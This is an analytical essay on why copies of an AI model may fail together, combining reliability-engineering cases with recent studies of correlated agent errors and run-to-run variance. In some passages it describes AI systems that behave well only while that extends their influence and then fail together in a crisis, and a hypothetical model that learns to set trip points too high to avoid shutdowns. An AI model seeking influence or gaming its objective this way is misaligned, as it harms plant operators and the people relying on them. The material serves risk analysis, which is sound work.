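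Checking is the clearest case of such reliance. Suppose a plant has three checkers, each of whom misses a certain kind of error with probability 0.01, and the error gets through only if all three miss it. If they are independent, the chance of that is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. If either all of them miss the error or none does, the chance is one in a hundred, the same as with one checker. The paper *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to methods for keeping AI systems safe. If the failures of ten methods are perfectly correlated, using all ten gives no more protection than using one.

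Most real arrangements fall between these extremes, and engineers have had a simple way to describe them since 1975, when K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model. It divides a unit's failure rate into an independent part and a part due to common causes, with $\beta$ as the fraction due to common causes. Applied to checkers who each fail with probability $m$, it gives

$$P(\text{all three fail}) \approx \beta m + [(1-\beta)m]^3$$

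With $m = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the common-cause term is 0.001 and the other term is less than one in a million, so the total is about one in a thousand. With a common-cause share of only a tenth, the three checkers all fail together about a thousand times as often as independent ones would. Adding a fourth or even a tenth checker would hardly change the figure, because the common-cause term does not depend on the number of checkers. Rausand and Lundteigen show the same thing for safety equipment by comparing a pair of units, at least one of which must work, with a trio, at least two of which must work. The independent part of the failure probability is three times as large for the trio, but the common-cause part is the same.

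Analysts usually set $\beta$ by judgement, using checklists. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 can give values as high as 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen also report criticism that many questions in the IEC checklist are ambiguous and that nobody explains the scores. These values describe equipment that can wear out, and none comes from observing AI models. For copies, $\beta$ would be the fraction of the failure probability that comes from a shared disposition. It could be close to 0 for slips and close to 1 for a mistaken rule.

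In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) build a similar model for groups of AI agents. With probability $r$ all the agents in a group share one outcome, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. Every pair of agents therefore has a correlation of exactly $r$, and the variance formula above holds. For two agents, the model has the same form as THERP's rule for dependence between two people. Liu and colleagues state that agents with the same base model and prompt often make the same systematic errors. They tested their theory mainly in synthetic simulations.

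Such all-or-nothing models have a weakness when there are many copies, because one correlation does not determine the chance that all of them fail. With a thousand agents, $m = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$, Liu and colleagues' model gives a 1 in 2,000 chance that all thousand fail. If the AI model's propensity to fail instead varies smoothly around 1%, following a beta distribution with the same mean and the same $r$, the expected number of failures is still 10 and the standard deviation still about 22, but the chance of a thousand failures is practically zero. An experimenter who has measured only how often pairs of copies fail together cannot tell these situations apart.

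### Design faults and worn parts

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone thought of replacing operators with language models. The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 61508 in 1997, and Ladkin (2008) notes that the British safety regulator uses it to judge whether a critical system is as safe as is reasonably practicable. The standard distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time when a part degrades, such as when a contact corrodes. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, such as a mistake in the specification, and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or similar factors.

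The boundary between random and systematic failures is not always clear. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, found the standard's definitions mystifying and raised the case of stray photons that flip a bit in a computer's memory. But the distinction affects how failure rates are calculated. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, reports that the committee behind such standards decided to count random failures in the probability calculation and leave out systematic ones, because it thought a change could fix them permanently. A failure rate calculated this way does not account for design faults. A disposition shared by every copy of a model is much more like a design fault than a worn part, and a second unit of the same design does not protect against it.

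The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a well-documented example. The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure its orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby. According to the official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), the software in both units failed about 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, when it tried to convert a number too large to fit in a 16-bit integer. The same error shut down the standby unit first and the active unit within the next 72-millisecond cycle, so the main computer had no backup to switch to. The computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

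The faulty conversion belonged to a routine that served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket on which the software had worked well. The number that overflowed depended on horizontal velocity, which was much higher early in Ariane 5's flight than in Ariane 4's. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of such an error and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin made an overflow impossible. In the valve example's terms, the Ariane 4 units presumably had the disposition too, since their software was practically the same, but condition C had never arisen there.

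Lions and colleagues trace the decision to shut down a unit after any error to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. If a part breaks at random in one unit, it makes sense to turn that unit off and rely on the other. If the fault is in the design, the same rule turns off both units, as it did here, even though their hardware was healthy. The inquiry recommended instead assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.

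The Ariane units were perfectly correlated in all three senses. They ran the same code, the code gave the same result for the same number, and both were on the same rocket, so they received the large number almost simultaneously. Vehicles in a fleet are further apart, but they can still fail in the same way. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

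Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes software that could wrongly predict where a vehicle would go if it was being towed at a persistent angle. Waymo listed 444 units as potentially affected and reported that 100% of them had the defect. Two of the 444 had collided with a pickup being towed this way. The others had the same defect but, as far as the filing shows, had never met the condition that would have revealed it.

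With a human taxi fleet, the first collision would have been evidence about the first driver but only weak evidence about the second, although a truck in such an odd position might confuse many people. Two collisions with one vehicle are also not enough to calculate a failure rate, and the filing does not report whether other Waymo cars passed the pickup safely. But Waymo treated the defect as extending beyond the two cars and updated the software in all the affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

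The repair shows an advantage of replication that the variance formula leaves out. A taxi company that found a bad habit in two drivers would have to retrain hundreds of others one by one and could not be sure that each had changed, whereas Waymo could correct one program and install it in every car. Copies are better than people in this respect if the first failures are small and far enough apart for someone to learn from them. On Ariane 5, the failures were less than a tenth of a second apart. Waymo's two collisions were several minutes apart, which was too little time to save the second car, but the update began nine days later and may have kept other cars from repeating the mistake for months.

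### How the concern reached AI

Writing on AI risk contains each of these ideas in some form, though usually for a slightly different purpose. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a future point at which society could no longer recover from "a correlated automation failure". In this scenario, training produces systems that tend to extend their own influence and that behave well as long as this helps them do so. During a war, a disaster or a serious cyberattack, some of them stop behaving well. As the disturbance grows, more and more automated systems face conditions unlike those of their training and fail in turn.

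In this scenario, even systems with quite different weights could fail together, because their incentives change at the same time or because each failure upsets the conditions under which the others work. The second mechanism is a cascade, which Smith and Watson would not count as common-cause failure. Christiano's argument nevertheless gives the most troubling version of condition C, a situation in which failure is unrecoverable and, because the situation has never occurred before, absent from every earlier error count. If the systems were also copies, they would respond to it in the same way even without a cascade or separate incentives.

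Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian organisation that studies AI risk, come closer to the argument from copies. They name "monoculture collapse" as one of six ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. Agents built on the same or similar models may go wrong simultaneously on the same input, so a design that relies on redundancy fails. In their invented example, a bank's five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model, miss a new kind of fraud because that model misreads a certain pattern of language. The system reports high confidence because all five agree. They distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents persuade one another of a wrong answer. Hiding agents' answers from one another may reduce conformity bias, but it does not remove a weakness that all of them had from the start.

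Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer, adds that such a failure is hard to notice because it looks like corroboration. A third approval is strong evidence that the work is sound if the checkers are independent, but it adds nothing to the first if they are copies that always respond alike. The institute says the idea was still largely theoretical when it published its report in mid-2025.

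The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science published in February 2026 and written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that agents with the same base model or tools may show correlated failures, citing the Gradient Institute's work. It says that evidence for deployed systems "remains limited", but that the risk may grow as systems of several agents become more common. The algebra allows $r$ to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on what the weights contain, so finding its value for a particular model and task requires running copies of the model and counting how often they fail together.

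## How often copies, different models and different people fail together

Two copies of a model may fail the same task because the task is hard, in which case a different model or a person might have failed it too. Joint failures are evidence of a shared disposition only if copies fail together more often than different models or different people do on the same tasks.

### Hard tasks and joint failures

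Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s when they studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the majority answer is used. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains the idea behind it, which is that people who work separately should make different mistakes, so two correct programs can outvote a faulty one.

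Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work does not make failures independent. They imagine a population of programmers who could write the program. For each input $x$, $\theta(x)$ is the share of that population whose programs would fail on it. They called this function the intensity of coincident errors, and it is now usually known as the difficulty function. On any one input, two randomly chosen programmers fail independently of each other, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

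$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)), \qquad m = E[\theta(X)]$$

If failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be $m^2$ alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They give the example of two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

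The effect is much larger when failures are rare. In one of their invented examples, every program handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and even the hardest input makes only a tenth of the programs fail. The average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, although the correlation between their failures is only about 0.03. A majority vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

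The formula needs one more term for copies. Let $p_a(x)$ be the failure propensity of agent $a$ on task $x$, and let $\theta(x)$ be its average over a population of agents. If chance decides each run separately, then

$$P(\text{two different agents fail}) = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

$$P(\text{two copies of one agent fail}) = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}_a(p_a(X))\big]$$

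The last term is the variance between agents on the same task, averaged over tasks, and it is the only amount that sharing weights adds to the rate of joint failure. If each task were equally hard for every agent, two copies of one agent would fail together no more often than two different agents. An experiment therefore has to measure both copies and different agents, preferably on the same tasks.

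### Programs by 27 students

The best-known measurement of how often different people fail together comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor in an imaginary anti-missile system. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted only programs that passed 200 random tests. They then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

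Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests, and six of them never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

In their published counts, the 351 pairs formed by the 27 programs had 4,550 joint failures, about 36 times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently. Yet in a typical pair, both programs failed only about 0.9% of the tests that at least one of them failed, and the correlation between two programs was about 0.02. Some pairs failed together much more often. A program from the University of California at Irvine failed all 323 tests that one program from the University of Virginia failed.

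Knight and Leveson also examined the faults. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue on a computer that keeps a limited number of digits. More than one programmer had checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and had forgotten 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The students had also given similar answers on a questionnaire about which parts of the problem were most difficult.

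These programs' failures are more like the dispositions in the valve example than like slips. If a programmer misunderstands a point of geometry, the program fails every time that point matters. Knight and Leveson could not tell why the misunderstandings coincided. Some parts of the problem may be hard for everyone, or testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The difficulty function does not separate these causes either, because it includes everything that makes a population fail on an input, including a bad textbook that all the programmers used. Control-room crews may similarly share a wrong rule from training.

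The programmers were mostly inexperienced, and the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson point out that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the common mistakes, but they warn that the result may not extend to other applications.

### Requiring different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model covers teams with a free hand. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended it to teams that use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this forced diversity, because a higher design authority imposes the differences. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

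$$P(\text{both fail}) = m_A m_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X))$$

If the two methods make different inputs difficult, the covariance can be small or negative. Suppose programs written with method A have a 2% chance of failing on half the inputs and never fail on the rest, while method B has the opposite pattern. Both methods have an average failure rate of 1%, but a program written with A and one written with B never fail together. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10,000 inputs on average. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends an earlier hardware model in the same way and also finds that forced diversity could in theory lead to fewer joint failures than independence would.

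Littlewood and Miller also showed that the choice of input and the choice of program are mathematically interchangeable. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, two programs receive the same random input, and the extra joint failures come from differences between inputs. In the valve example, the input is fixed at condition C and two copies share the result of one random training process, so the extra joint failures come from differences between the models that training could have produced.

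Experiments on copies usually keep the model fixed and vary the task. They can show whether copies of that model fail on the same tasks, but not how often training produces a model with a particular fault, because they test only one model. The correlation they measure is therefore not quite the same as $r$ in the valve example.

### Two copies on the same mission

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, an August 2026 preprint by three independent researchers, reports the largest experiment of this kind. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave pairs of AI agents small office tasks from retail and finance, such as totalling orders, applying refund policies, checking transaction limits or adding compulsory disclaimers. An agent failed if it broke any firm rule of its task. Ordinary code did the scoring, so no AI model's judgement could make the agents' results look alike.

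In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another. The first agent was always Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights. The second was another copy of Mistral Small, a smaller model from the same company, or Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. Each combination completed 6,000 missions.

Of two copies of the same model, the first failed 39.4% of missions and the second 37.2%. Both failed 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. At least one copy failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those (90.0%); independence would have made this about 24%. The correlation between the two outcomes (phi) was 0.916.

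With Gemma as the second agent, the overlap fell to 79% and phi to 0.82. With the smaller Mistral model, they were 74% and 0.75. These figures don't show that a model from another company fails more like the original than one from the same company, because the smaller Mistral model failed 51% of its missions, and many of those failures had no counterpart to match, which lowers the overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also report the odds ratio, which is much less sensitive to differences in failure rate. It compares the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed with the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. The two substitutes did not differ clearly on this measure, so changing the company as well as the model made no clear further difference. This is weak evidence about companies in general, since there was only one substitute of each kind.

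A handoff exaggerates the resemblance between agents, since the second agent may fail only because the first gave it bad material. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which the agents worked in parallel and never saw one another's output. In one, three agents did the same mission and a program took a two-out-of-three vote. Two copies working this way had an overlap of about 83%, so passing on errors cannot explain most of the effect. Two of the three agents were always copies of Mistral Small, and their overlap stayed between 83% and 85% whichever model the third agent used. Any general change in the missions or the computers would probably have changed that figure too.

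Two different models working in parallel still overlapped on 62% to 64% of missions. The published overlaps and odds ratios imply a correlation of about 0.84 for two copies and 0.6 to 0.65 for two different models. The correlation between different models is therefore about three-quarters of the correlation between copies. Task difficulty could explain up to that three-quarters, and the remaining quarter or so may come from shared weights.

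The split is uncertain in both directions. Different models may have learned from much of the same text, so some of the three-quarters may reflect similar training rather than difficulty. Two copies are also equally capable, whereas two different models usually are not. If each model failed every mission above a certain difficulty, two equally capable models would fail the same missions even if they had nothing else in common. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider this mixing of identity and ability the most serious threat to their interpretation. The handoff experiment is some evidence against it, because the overlap fell even though Gemma failed almost as often as Mistral Small (36.9% and 37.9%). But Gemma's failure rate there depended partly on the work it received.

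The missions may also have caused some of the overlap, because they came from only six generators, each producing one type of task. If all the models always failed two of the six types and passed the rest, any two models would overlap completely. Counts for each type of task would show how much of the overlap this explains.

Even so, the correlation of 0.84 in the parallel result means that if Mistral Small failed a mission once, it would probably fail it again. A second copy therefore adds little as a checker, whether the cause is a hard task or a peculiarity of the weights. In the handoff experiment, the second copy succeeded on only 8% of the missions that the first had failed.

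### Comparing copies with people

No study appears to have given the same tasks to pairs of model copies and pairs of people. The closest available comparison is between Knight and Leveson's students and the agents of Bhardwaj and colleagues. The students' figures are averages over all 351 pairs, and most of the correlations are derived from published counts.

| Pair | Overlap of failures | Correlation | Odds ratio |
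|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by two students | 0.9% | 0.02 | 27 |
| Two different AI models in parallel | 62–64% | 0.6–0.65 | 26–42 |
| Two copies of one model in parallel | 83% | 0.84 | 142 |
| Two copies of one model in a handoff | 90% | 0.92 | 784 |

The students' programs failed on fewer than one test in a thousand, while the AI agents failed on more than a third of missions. Failures overlap and correlate far more among the AI agents, whether copies or different models, than among the students, but both measures tend to be low when failures are rare. By the odds ratio, the link between failures is similar for students and different AI models, and several times stronger for two copies, as the argument from copies would lead us to expect. However, odds ratios from such different failure rates are not really comparable, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out about their own data, and the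 students and AI agents did unrelated tasks.

A fairer test would have an AI model write the anti-missile program 27 times. Knight and Leveson printed the full specification, and Shape of Code reports that people have begun having language models write many versions of one program because it has become cheap. The specification or discussions of it may have been in the model's training data, so it would be better still to use a new problem of the same kind, with new human volunteers.

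The evidence is also thin for the strongest current models. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two extra experiments in which newer models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Muse Spark 1.2 from Meta, handed work to Mistral Small. Grok failed 33 of 1,901 missions, and Mistral Small failed all of those and 80 more. Muse Spark returned so many empty answers that only 635 of the planned 2,000 missions were usable, and both agents failed on just one of them. Neither experiment paired two copies of the newer model, so the results don't show whether a strong model's rare failures are as consistent as a weak model's frequent ones.

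### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Copies' numerical estimates can also be wrong in the same direction, as when several analysts all overestimate a figure. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, another August preprint, Bara (2026) measured this with a small model from Anthropic's Haiku class. Each copy read a short memo about an invented company and estimated its quarterly revenue. The memo didn't state the total, so the copy had to calculate it from three figures. The memos were slightly wrong about the true revenue, as real sources often are.

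Each report therefore contains two errors:

$$R_i = \Theta + \varepsilon + \eta_i$$

Here $\Theta$ is the true revenue, $\varepsilon$ is the memo's error, which is the same for every copy that reads it, and $\eta_i$ is the error copy $i$ makes in reading the memo. If the reading errors of two copies have correlation $\gamma$, the average of $m$ reports has an error variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{R}_m - \Theta) = \sigma^2 + \gamma\nu^2 + \frac{(1-\gamma)\nu^2}{m}$$

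where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the memo's error and $\nu^2$ that of a reading error. Only the last part gets smaller as more copies read the memo. From 100 companies, Bara estimated $\sigma^2$ at about 2,519, $\nu^2$ at about 5,108 and $\gamma$ at 0.72. On 300 other companies, going from one report to 32 reduced the error variance by only about 18%. If the reading errors had been independent, it would have fallen by about 65%.

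Bara then calculated intervals that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report, they contained it 94.0% of the time. When the calculation treated 32 reports on one memo as 32 independent observations, the intervals were much too narrow and contained the true revenue only 26.3% of the time. With a method that accounted for the shared memo but assumed that the copies misread it independently, they contained it between 85% and 94% of the time. Also accounting for correlated reading errors raised this to between 94% and 95.3%. Bara calls this last method exploratory because it came after the simpler one failed.

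The memo therefore partly caused the drop to 26.3%. By the estimates above, 32 reports from copies would have been worth only about 2.8 independent ones even if the copies' reading errors had been independent. Because those errors are correlated, the reports are worth only about 1.2.

Bara's correlation, like a joint failure, could reflect either a weakness in the model or the difficulty of the task. All the copies read the same memo, and some memos may have been harder to add up than others. Bara traced a shortfall in the pilot to the model's unreliable arithmetic rather than ambiguous wording, which makes a fault in the model plausible. But no second model read the same memos, so the study can't show whether they were hard only for this model or for any reader. Bara considered a larger model but rejected it because it gave no control over sampling randomness.

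The copies' errors were also specific to the memo. When 16 copies each read a different memo about the same company, treating their reports as independent worked well, and the resulting intervals contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time. When all 16 read the same memo, the intervals contained it 40.0% of the time. The model's estimates were only about 11 units too low on average, compared with a typical reading error of about 71 units, so it did not have a strong bias in one direction across memos. A shared disposition can cause large errors on each memo and still have little effect on the average over many memos.

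A supervisor who sees only the reports of two agents would have trouble telling whether they reached their answers independently or one copied the other, because the reports could be word for word the same in both cases. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time, and both answer yes to a question for which yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the second copied the first, the answer is 70% likely to be right. If they reached it independently, it is about 84.5% likely to be right.

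Bara also tested software meant to count each source only once by grouping similar reports. More varied wording increased the number of groups by an average of 1.4, while raising the number of sources from one to four increased it by only 0.04. The wording was deliberately artificial, but the result shows that reports from copies can look varied without being independent.

### Whether several models make a population

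The earlier calculation for a plant with ten independently trained models assumed that each had an independent chance of containing the fault. The evidence does not support that assumption for ordinary mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three equally tempting wrong answers, unrelated guesses would match a third of the time. Wrong answers are seldom equally tempting, so some of the difference between 60% and a third may come from questions that would mislead people in the same way. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often they fail together.

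More troublingly for the remedy, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as capability rose, even with a measure that discounts the agreement of accurate models that are simply both right. They also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. No study seems to have repeated either measurement on the leading models of 2026.

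Different kinds of software do not always fail independently either. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2026 study by McDonnell and colleagues, who used three conventional machine-learning programs of different types to detect computer intrusions and predict hospital readmissions. The programs made errors together about 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

The variance formula for replicated agents, which makes $N$ agents equivalent to $N/[1+(N-1)r]$ independent ones, gives a rough estimate of the benefit of diversity. At the correlations in the table for agents working in parallel, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents and ten different models to about 1.5. Ten of the students' programs would be equivalent to more than eight independent ones. These figures include joint failures caused by hard tasks, which would affect a human workforce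 too, and the students' figure comes from a different task with a much lower failure rate. Still, they suggest that on tasks like these missions, replacing copies with different models does only a little to restore the averaging out of everyday mistakes.

Adding more models can make a majority vote worse. Eckhardt and Lee show that if more than half of a population fails on some input, a larger committee is more likely to get that input wrong. In one of their hypothetical examples, seven programs do better than any larger number. The benefit of adding models therefore depends on choosing ones that tend to fail on different tasks, as in Littlewood and Miller's version of the formula. The fact that models come from different companies is poor evidence that they do.

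The argument from copies mainly concerns rarer faults than these, such as a tendency to disobey instructions in an unusual emergency. Nobody has measured how often separately trained models share such tendencies. If a tendency arises from an accident in one training run, a second model will probably not have it, and ten models may be close to ten independent draws. If it arises from a training method that all developers use, buying models from ten developers may not make a shared failure any less likely. The correlations for arithmetic and refund policies don't show which origin is more likely.

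## Whether random sampling restores independence

In the valve example, a thousand copies fail together because a faulty model sets the valve wrongly every time condition C arises. Real language models are seldom that uniform. They draw their output at random, so two answers to the same question usually differ in wording and sometimes in substance. Someone defending the plant's plan could therefore argue that the thousand copies fail independently. On this view, even if the weights make the wrong setting possible, one copy may produce it while the next does not, and the failures should average out much as they do among people.

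### How a language model draws its output

A language model writes one token at a time. For each possible next token $k$, it computes a score $z_k$ from its weights and the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The computer then picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The temperature setting $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.

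Suppose a model must choose "open" or "closed" as the next word, and the correct word, "closed", scores higher by 2. The model picks the wrong word 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, 27% at 2, and just under 2% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the higher-scoring word approaches 100%. If "open" scored higher by 2 instead, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the error rate from 88% to 98%. A lower temperature therefore makes copies of the model more alike, whether they are right or wrong.

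Runs can differ even at temperature zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how computers do arithmetic under varying loads. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because rounding removes each small number. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. A server that handles many requests at once may add the same numbers in a different order from one moment to the next. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the two runs then continue from different texts. Users cannot set the temperature on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

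### One propensity and many draws

Different wording does not always mean a different outcome. Two copies may explain the valve procedure in different words and then set the valve the same way. What matters is the total probability of all the outputs that end in failure. For weights $w$ and context $x$, at a given temperature, that is

$$p(w,x) = \sum_{y\,\in\,\text{failures}} \;\prod_{t} P_w(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

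where $y$ is a complete output and $y_t$ its $t$-th token. Everything on the right-hand side is the same for every copy with the same weights and context, so all the copies have one failure propensity. Each run is a separate draw from it, as long as the copies use separate random numbers and do not read one another's output. In an agent that uses tools, $p$ also includes any chance variation in how the tools respond.

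The runs are therefore independent given $p$, so someone who knows $p$ would not change their forecast for the next copy after learning that one failed. If $p$ is unknown, the first failure is evidence about all the other copies.

Suppose training has a 1% chance of producing a model that sets the valve wrongly in 30% of runs in condition C, and otherwise produces one that never does. If a thousand copies each meet condition C once, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 300, give or take 14. The chance that all thousand fail is around 1 in $10^{525}$, but if the model has the fault, the chance that none fail is also tiny ($0.7^{1000}$, or about 1 in $10^{155}$). Whether the plant has no failures or hundreds therefore still depends on a single chance outcome in training.

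Before anyone has seen a run, each copy has a 0.3% chance of failing. Once one copy has failed, the chance for every other copy jumps to 30%. With the formula for the correlation between two copies' outcomes,

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.3^2 - 0.003^2}{0.003 \times 0.997} \approx 0.30$$

The correlation between outcomes has fallen from 1 to 0.30, although the copies' propensities are still identical. For any rare fault of this kind, $r$ is close to the faulty model's failure rate, so a fault that shows up in 3% of that model's runs gives a correlation of about 0.03.

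The random fault causes 3 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Both figures are about 30% of those for the fault that always acts. Randomness therefore makes a faulty model fail less often, but the standard deviation is still about ten times the mean, so the number of failures is no more predictable relative to its average. A thousand people hired separately, each with a 0.3% chance of failing, would also have 3 failures on average, but with a standard deviation of only 1.7.

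### Bias and variance in repeated answers

How much of a model's error is random is a question that Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to answer by experiment. They put the same questions to a fixed model at least 30 times each and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors follow no consistent pattern.

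They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but variance made up substantially more of the error in the longer runs. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, variance's share of the error stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

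Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This appears to support the idea that randomness makes copies independent. But a large variance share is compatible with a shared fault. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, a model with failure propensity $p$ has a mean squared error of $p$, which splits into

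$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The variance share is therefore $1-p$. For the model that fails in 30% of runs, variance makes up 70% of the error, yet a thousand copies still produce about 300 failures. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 runs, the share is 99.999%. By this measure, any failure that happens in fewer than half of runs is mostly variance, even if the weights determine its frequency exactly.

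This split is exact for each unit test in their software tasks. Their main measure for multiple-choice questions uses log probabilities and follows a different formula. The arithmetic also does not account for their finding about long reasoning, since harder tasks have higher failure rates, which alone would tend to lower the variance share.

There is also a difference in what counts as variance. Statisticians traditionally estimate it by training a model many times, so differences between the trained models are part of the variance. Hägele and colleagues keep one model and rerun it, and an accident of training therefore counts as bias. Separating the two sources of randomness gives three parts:

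$$m = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p) + E[p(1-p)]$$

For the model with a 1% chance of a 30% fault, they are:

| Source of error | Amount | Share | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate over all possible trainings | 0.000009 | 0.3% | Nothing |
| Differences between trained models | 0.000891 | 29.7% | Independently trained models |
| Luck in each run | 0.0021 | 70% | More runs of the same model |

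Using a thousand copies divides the last part by a thousand and leaves the other two unchanged. Using people hired separately would also average out the second part.

Hägele and colleagues observed this pattern in real answers. They collected 320 responses from o4-mini to every question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to one over the number of responses averaged, and bias did not change. That is what the theory predicts for runs that are independent once the model and question are fixed. (Each prompt also included a random choice of worked examples, so some of the scatter came from the context.)

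A majority vote among copies has the same limit. With eleven copies, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time if each copy has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong answer, and about 92% of the time if each has a 70% chance. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for agents that act in the world, because nobody can reset the situation after each attempt.

Their caveat about badly specified training goals is the most relevant to harmful dispositions. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. They think the second gap was small in their experiments, where the tasks had well-defined targets. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, this gap would come to account for most of the error as more capable models become less random and better at meeting the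 objective. For example, a model rewarded for avoiding shutdowns might learn to set trip points too high, like the technician Swain and Guttmann describe, and every copy would have that habit. Questions with an answer key provide little evidence about such faults, so the results cannot show that harmful dispositions will be as random as mistakes in science questions.

### Agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

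Rabanser and colleagues measured run-to-run variation in agents that carry out tasks with tools. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at task $t$, its outcome consistency over $n$ tasks is

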